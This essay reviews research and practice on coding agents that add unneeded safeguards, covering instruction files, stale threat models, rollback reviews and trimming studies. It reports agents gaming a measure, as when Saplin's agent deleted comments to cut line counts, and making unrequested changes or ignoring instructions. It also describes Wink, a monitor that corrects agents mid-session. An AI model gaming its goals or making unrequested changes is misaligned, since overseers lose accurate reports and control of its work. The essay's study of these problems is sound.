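Instruction files don't reliably make programs more correct. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 288 times on tasks from three real repositories and found that the files had no measurable effect on correctness. The agents mostly failed at designing or connecting the code, which a file of project facts couldn't fix. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), agents with such files ran more tests and cost more, without a meaningful gain in success. A file that recommends thorough testing may therefore add unnecessary work.

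### Rules that fade or conflict

Instructions can lose their effect during a long session. Anthropic warns that Claude's performance degrades as its context window, the text it can consider at once, fills up. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports an exploratory result from 1,650 Claude Code sessions, in which the odds of following an instruction fell as the agent wrote more functions. The structure of the instruction file made no detectable difference. One r/codex user warned that rules can disappear when the harness summarises earlier conversation to save space.

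Newer models may follow instructions more reliably in long sessions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes that model's instruction following as consistent throughout its million-token context window. Starting a new session for each task still takes little effort, and it makes the harness load the threat model again.

When a program can check a rule, enforcing it is more dependable than reminding the model. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a tool that turned instructions into automatic checks achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% for the same instructions in the prompt alone. A linter can reject every handler that catches all exceptions, but it can't determine whether the nightly file needs a hash.

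Conflicting instructions are another problem. Anthropic found that some Claude Code requests contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, skills and user's request conflicted. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning.

Conflicting instructions can also affect which safeguards the agent adds. Suppose the project file calls for idempotency keys, labels that let a service recognise a repeated request, but the user tells the agent to do exactly what the task asks. The keys are useful for payments but unnecessary in a program that only reads data, and the agent has to guess which instruction matters more.

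A team can avoid many conflicts between instructions by stating which one takes priority. For example, it could write that a program's threat model overrides general advice to "make code robust".

### When the threat model goes out of date

Suppose a supplier takes over the nightly export, but the note still contains "Our own export job writes the file". The format can now change without warning, so schema validation has become useful. An agent that trusts the note will leave the validation out.

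Xu and Wu show how strongly agents trust outdated instructions. They created 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the code consistently used another. For example, the file might say to report progress with `print` when every existing module used a logging tool. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project.

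When the agents weren't told whether to follow the outdated file, 90.1% of their choices matched it. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file. The sentence told agents to follow the existing code when documentation disagrees with it, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and every run passed its tests.

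That sentence works for descriptions of how the code is written, but it could undermine a threat model. If the note requires a date check and the existing script lacks one, the code is wrong and the agent shouldn't follow it. The agent also can't learn from the code that a supplier now writes the file. A better instruction for a threat model is to report any disagreement between the note and the code, and to ask which is right if the answer affects a safeguard.

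Many teams rarely update these files. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories, which found that 73.8% of the AI configuration files had never changed after they were created. Popular public projects seem to do better, since the GitHub census found that people had edited about four in five sets of instructions. It helps to include a date, an owner's name, and a condition for reviewing the note, such as "Check this again if anyone else starts writing the file."

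### When an instruction removes a needed guard

Telling an agent to leave out unnecessary safeguards can make it leave out necessary ones too. If a prompt says not to handle failures that can't happen, the agent has to decide which failures are impossible, and it may wrongly assume, for example, that a file is always current. Anthropic describes a similar effect in code review, where Opus 5 may take an instruction to "be conservative" literally and report fewer of the problems it finds.

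The "Must not happen" line reduces this risk by naming a failure that the agent might otherwise ignore. For a program that handles outside data, the note should also name the trust boundary, as in "Anyone can submit this form, so check every field and who is allowed to change the order." Wu and colleagues found that agents almost never enforce an access policy that the instructions leave out.

A note can't list every danger, so it should include an instruction to report serious risks it doesn't cover. The agent can describe such a risk in a sentence and let the owner decide whether the program needs another guard. The team should also have tests for the failures that matter most. If an agent is later told to simplify the nightly script and deletes the date check, the stale-file test will fail.

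## Reviewing a change and taking safeguards out

Agents break even clear instructions fairly often, so a finished change may still contain safeguards the program doesn't need. A rollback review asks of each part of a change whether it can be taken out again. Few developers use that name. They talk about a "clean-up" or about "deslopping" the code, and *Clean AI Slop*, a skill for coding agents, responds to requests in those words. The steps are:

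1. List every guard, fallback, provenance gate and test that the change adds.
2. Name the failure that each one answers.
3. Look for evidence that the failure can occur here and that nothing else handles it.
4. Remove whatever has no such evidence, one kind per commit. (A commit is a saved set of changes that version control can undo separately.)
5. After each commit, rerun the tests that check outcomes.
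6. Watch for failures in use, and undo the relevant commit if one appears.

The second step only works if the failure is specific enough to check. A reviewer can look up whether "the export job writes an order without a price", but "the input might be bad" is too vague. An agent can help with the third step as long as it points to evidence a person can verify, such as a line in the scheduler's settings or a report of a past incident, and not just a plausible story about what might go wrong.

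The outcome tests have to exist before anyone deletes code. Tessl's *remove ai slops*, another clean-up skill, requires passing tests of the program's behaviour before the agent removes any code, and undoes edits that fail verification.

### The nightly file, commit by commit

The team begins by adding the date check and its test. It then deletes the 20 tests of wording and internal calls, since they would fail during harmless deletions and distract from failures that matter. The 15 tests of unneeded guards go with the guards. (The split of lines and tests between commits is invented, like the script.)

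| Commit | What the reviewer finds | Lines left | Tests left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 310 | 38 |
| 1. Add the date check and its test | The export job sometimes leaves yesterday's file in place | 313 | 39 |
| 2. Delete tests of wording and internal calls | Nobody relies on these details | 313 | 19 |
| 3. Delete the fallback to an archived file | The scheduler reports a missing file, and the fallback hides it | 288 | 17 |
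| 4. Delete the retries | The team can rerun the load, and the report may be late | 268 | 16 |
| 5. Delete the hash and manifest checks | The export job writes both files, and the owner accepts the risk of tampering | 208 | 13 |
| 6. Delete the schema validation | The team controls the format, and the load stops at a row it can't read | 138 | 7 |
| 7. Delete the lock | The scheduler starts one load a night, and people rerun it only after it has stopped | 123 | 6 |
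| 8. Delete the atomic writes | The load is already a single transaction | 98 | 5 |
| 9. Delete the configuration and legacy support | There is one file format and one table | 48 | 4 |
| 10. Delete all but one line of logging | The scheduler reports failures | 29 | 4 |

Separate commits make it easy to reverse one decision later. Suppose the database restarts during the load twice in the next month, and the sales report is late both times. If the team decides that the delays matter after all, it can revert the fourth commit to restore the retries without bringing back the harmful fallback.

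The order also matters where two safeguards cover the same failure. Both the transaction and the atomic writes protect the table from a half-finished load, so every test still passes if either one is deleted. A reviewer who tried each deletion separately could conclude that neither was needed and delete both, leaving the table unprotected. The team avoids this by keeping earlier deletions in place when it reruns the tests. If someone deleted the atomic writes and then the transaction, the test that an unreadable row leaves the old table intact would fail. Goel and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of separate deletions in their own measurements, because they undid one block of code at a time.

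### Removing a guard that was needed

The main danger of a rollback review is removing a safeguard the program needs, and passing tests offer only partial protection against this. Goel and colleagues examined 3,559 blocks of agent-written code that had been classed as unneeded based on the benchmark's tests. A model wrote short scripts that called the code with and without each block and compared the results. Removing the block changed the program's behaviour in 88.5% of cases. In 35.5%, the version with the block behaved like the developers' own fix and the version without it did not, so deleting every block classed as unneeded would have removed a lot of useful code.

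Before deleting a guard, a reviewer can write an input that should trigger it and run the program on that input with and without the guard. With a file that has no `cents` column, both versions of the nightly script stop and leave the table unchanged, although the error messages differ. With no file at all, only the short version, with its guards removed, stops, which is the change the team wanted. If the results differ and nobody can explain why that is acceptable, the guard should stay.

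A review prompt on the site Entire tells the reviewing agent to examine each deleted line, name the behaviour or invariant it enforced, and look for where the new code enforces it. If the agent can't find this, it reports a possible loss, such as a missing guard, a narrower validation or a deleted test that covered a real case. This check is useful for any clean-up, including one done by hand.

Watching the program afterwards catches frequent failures but is a poor way to detect rare ones. If a failure has probability *p* each night, the chance of not seeing it in *n* nights is:

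```
chance of seeing nothing = (1 − p)^n
```

A failure that happens about once a year has a 92% chance of not occurring in 30 nights. Even the stale file, which occurs five times a year, has a 66% chance of not occurring in that time. A month without either failure is therefore weak evidence that the team doesn't need a guard against them.

Undoing a commit restores the code but doesn't recover leaked medical records or refund customers who paid twice. If a guard sits at a trust boundary or prevents damage that is hard to reverse, the reviewer should keep it unless there is evidence that the failure it guards against can't occur or that something else prevents it.

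### Discarding the change, trimming it or asking for a second pass

If most of a change is surplus because the agent lacked basic facts, it can be quicker for the developer to discard it, add a threat model to the request and ask again in a new session than to remove safeguards one by one. The nightly script is a good candidate for this. However, someone has to review the new version from the beginning, and it may get something wrong that the old version got right. Most changes also contain less waste than the script. Goel and colleagues found that, in SWE-bench Verified, about 11% of the code blocks in an average agent patch (a set of changes to existing code) were unneeded, so starting again would usually discard far more good code than bad.

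Trimming code by hand takes time, but a person may know facts that the code doesn't show. Sometimes a careful reader can find the relevant facts in the code itself. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) describes a change to Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software. The reviewer asked for the removal of a safeguard against a missing string, because the code had already established that the string was neither missing nor empty.

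Willison argues in *Anti-patterns* that whoever asked the agent for the code should do this first review before passing the code to colleagues. Willison also prefers several small changes to one large one, and notes that an agent can easily split its work into separate commits. Separate commits make the fourth step of a rollback review less tedious.

The remaining option is to have a model do a second pass. Goel and colleagues tested two ways to do this on patches that had already solved their tasks. In the first, a model had to justify every block of a patch and remove any it couldn't justify. This was usually the model that had written the patch, and otherwise a closely related model. In the second, a program removed one block at a time and left it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests still passed.

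| | Model audits the patch | Program removes blocks and runs tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code found | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Removals that were correct | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Patches that no longer worked | 1.8% | 10.9% |

The audit covered 6,345 patches, but only 2,495 had tests suitable for the second method, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Even so, models missed most of the waste but rarely broke anything, while the tests found more of it but also allowed many bad deletions, mostly of behaviour that no test exercised. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests passed barely helped, because most of the unneeded code had already been written by then.

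*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) got better results from automatic removal by using the agent's history. The program first tries to remove everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then everything in one file, then individual edits, and reruns the tests each time. In one Linux fix, only three of the 21 changed lines were necessary. Across four agents working on the Linux kernel, the method shortened patches by 17.9–32.9% on average. The share of patches that stopped the crash and matched the developers' fix changed by at most slightly more than one percentage point.

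Mathai and colleagues also used models, mainly Gemini 3 Flash, to shrink the same patches. Given only the final patch, the models cut 2.1–5.5% of its length, and 3.8–6.8% of the results were invalid, for instance because the bug had returned. Given only the history of edits, they cut 10.5–13.4%, but 25.5–44.9% of the results were invalid. Newer models may do better. All these experiments measured unneeded code in general, so they don't show how well either method handles safeguards.

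*Refine After Generation* (2026) requires any shorter patch to be correct, and notes that tests can make a patch plausible without proving it correct. A sensible approach is to have the agent list the safeguards and propose deletions, use tests to catch obvious damage, and let someone who knows the system decide what to remove.

### Agent reviewers that ask for more guards

A second review can also make the code longer. An agent asked to find problems can easily point to a missing check, and a developer who accepts every suggestion may put back what the rollback review removed. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) cites research showing that language models can systematically overcorrect when they review whether code meets its requirements. It therefore judges a review by whether the final program is more correct than the draft, and counts the reviewer's fixes separately from the faults the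 reviewer introduces.

Some requests for guards are justified, so a blanket instruction to ignore all such requests would be a mistake. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* found that ChatGPT identified a few null checks that human reviewers had also asked for, including one in the Apache Apollo project.

Models can also be too lenient when judging existing code. *What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) tracked 12,343 Python functions that agents had added in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before accepting. In the pull requests that someone revised, 9.9% of the functions had been deleted by the time the project accepted the change. When GPT-4o was shown the functions and asked to predict which would be deleted, it identified only 2.6% of the ones that were.

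In one case, GPT-4o predicted that a function would stay because it was readable and robust, but the project deleted it. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that such models confuse how good a piece of code is with whether the system needs it. GPT-4o is an old model and saw each function without the rest of the program, so it had little chance of judging whether the program needed it. Their own statistical model, based on features such as length, found 82.5% of the deleted functions, but only about one in 20 of the functions it flagged had been deleted, so it raises too many false alarms to be used for automatic deletion.

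A developer can reduce both errors by giving the reviewing agent the threat model and demanding the same evidence for old and new guards.

### Correcting an agent while it works

A reviewer can also intervene before the change is finished. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta in which a second model periodically reads an agent's session. If it detects misbehaviour, it inserts a correction that is visible to the agent but not to the user.

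To find out how common misbehaviour was, Nanda and colleagues had a model classify about 43,000 sessions from five weeks of normal use. About 29% contained at least one of four problems:

| Problem | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 15.95% |
| Repeated failures in using tools | 14.02% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.62% |
| Going round in circles | 5.21% |

Surplus guards could count as unrequested changes, or as failures to follow instructions, which include excessive editing. The study doesn't count them separately.

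Wink's corrections usually seemed to work. The agent recovered in 90.93% of the 5,194 sessions with one correction and in 79.07% of the 5,360 sessions with several. A language model judged these recoveries, mainly by checking that the problem did not return in the next 15 steps and that the agent made progress. Some agents would have recovered without a correction, as Nanda and colleagues observed when corrections arrived late.

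A 15-day controlled trial, with Wink on for half of the traffic, is better evidence of its effect. With Wink on, engineers had to intervene 4.2% less often per session, and agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. These gains are useful but much smaller than the recovery rates might suggest.

In a manually examined sample of Wink's successful recoveries, 17% came from telling the agent not to overdo the task. This correction may prevent the next unneeded guard, but "recovered" doesn't mean that the agent removed what it had already written. Wink therefore reduces the work of a rollback review but doesn't replace it.

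### Changes that people later revert

Sometimes people undo an agent's work after it has become part of the project. Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Code Doesn’t Stick*, studied 33,580 pull requests by Claude, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Codex, containing 86,315 commits. They found at least one reverting commit in 2.66% of the pull requests, from 0.7% for Codex to 7.6% for Copilot. They then examined 500 reverting commits by hand and sorted the reasons into eight categories, of which these were the most common:

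| Reason for the revert | Share |
|---|---|
| Unintended side effects and over-engineering | 22.33% |
| Code that doesn't work correctly | 22.13% |
| Poor code quality | 17.71% |
| Problems with dependencies | 12.47% |

In this study, the top category of reasons for reverting agents' code includes both over-engineering and side effects, and it leads incorrect code by about one commit in 500. Luo and colleagues reasonably cite the study as showing that over-engineering is a leading reason for these reverts, but over-engineering alone could account for a considerably smaller share than the whole category.

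Reverts are also rare, and agents' commits aren't necessarily reverted more often than people's. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) finds that 1.6% of people's commits were reverted, compared with 1.1% of Claude Code's. But revert rates are a poor measure of excessive caution. A redundant type check causes no visible failure, so it can stay in the program for years because nobody has an urgent reason to remove it.

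### Large clean-ups

When surplus code has built up over months, some developers remove it in one effort. Wilson's *We Deleted 5,600 Lines of Code with Claude (and Found 1 Bug)* describes removing a registry of cloud providers and their services that had taken weeks to build. The rewrite changed 194 files, adding 8,798 lines and deleting 14,411, and Wilson found one bug afterwards.

In *Spring Cleaning*, an autonomous agent describes ten pull requests it made in about 24 hours to gptme, the project it works on. The agent reports removing more than 5,500 lines, mostly dead and duplicate code, although its list includes code it only moved or restructured. Splitting the work into ten pull requests at least let people review and undo each one separately.

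Saplin's *Debloating The AI-Grown Codebase* gives the most detailed account. Saplin had built a media player entirely with AI and had read little of the code. Over a long weekend, Saplin cut it from 19,772 lines to 13,509 (31.7%) with help from Claude Opus 4.8. Afterwards, all 335 tests passed and the app ran on an Android emulator and a Linux desktop. The clean-up also fixed two hidden bugs. Much of the reduction came from removing dead code, a layer that duplicated stored information, and a placeholder feature that had code throughout the program but did nothing. Saplin says the excess built up because each addition had seemed defensible when the agent made it.

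These are single projects described by the people or agent responsible, and none of the accounts includes a count of how many deleted lines were safeguards. Saplin's account is still useful because it shows what went wrong. The agent's goal was to reduce the number of lines, and it made some of its early progress by deleting comments. Many of the comments were worthless, but removing them didn't make the program simpler.

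Saplin used the experience to write a skill with rules against such shortcuts. The agent first records how much code the platform itself requires, then removes dead code before attempting anything riskier, such as a rewrite. Every few milestones, it classifies its savings as structural or superficial. If most are superficial, it must report either that it is gaming the count or that it has run out of real simplifications. Saplin warns that without a stopping rule, an agent may keep breaking, patching and re-expanding the code for as long as the prompt rewards activity.
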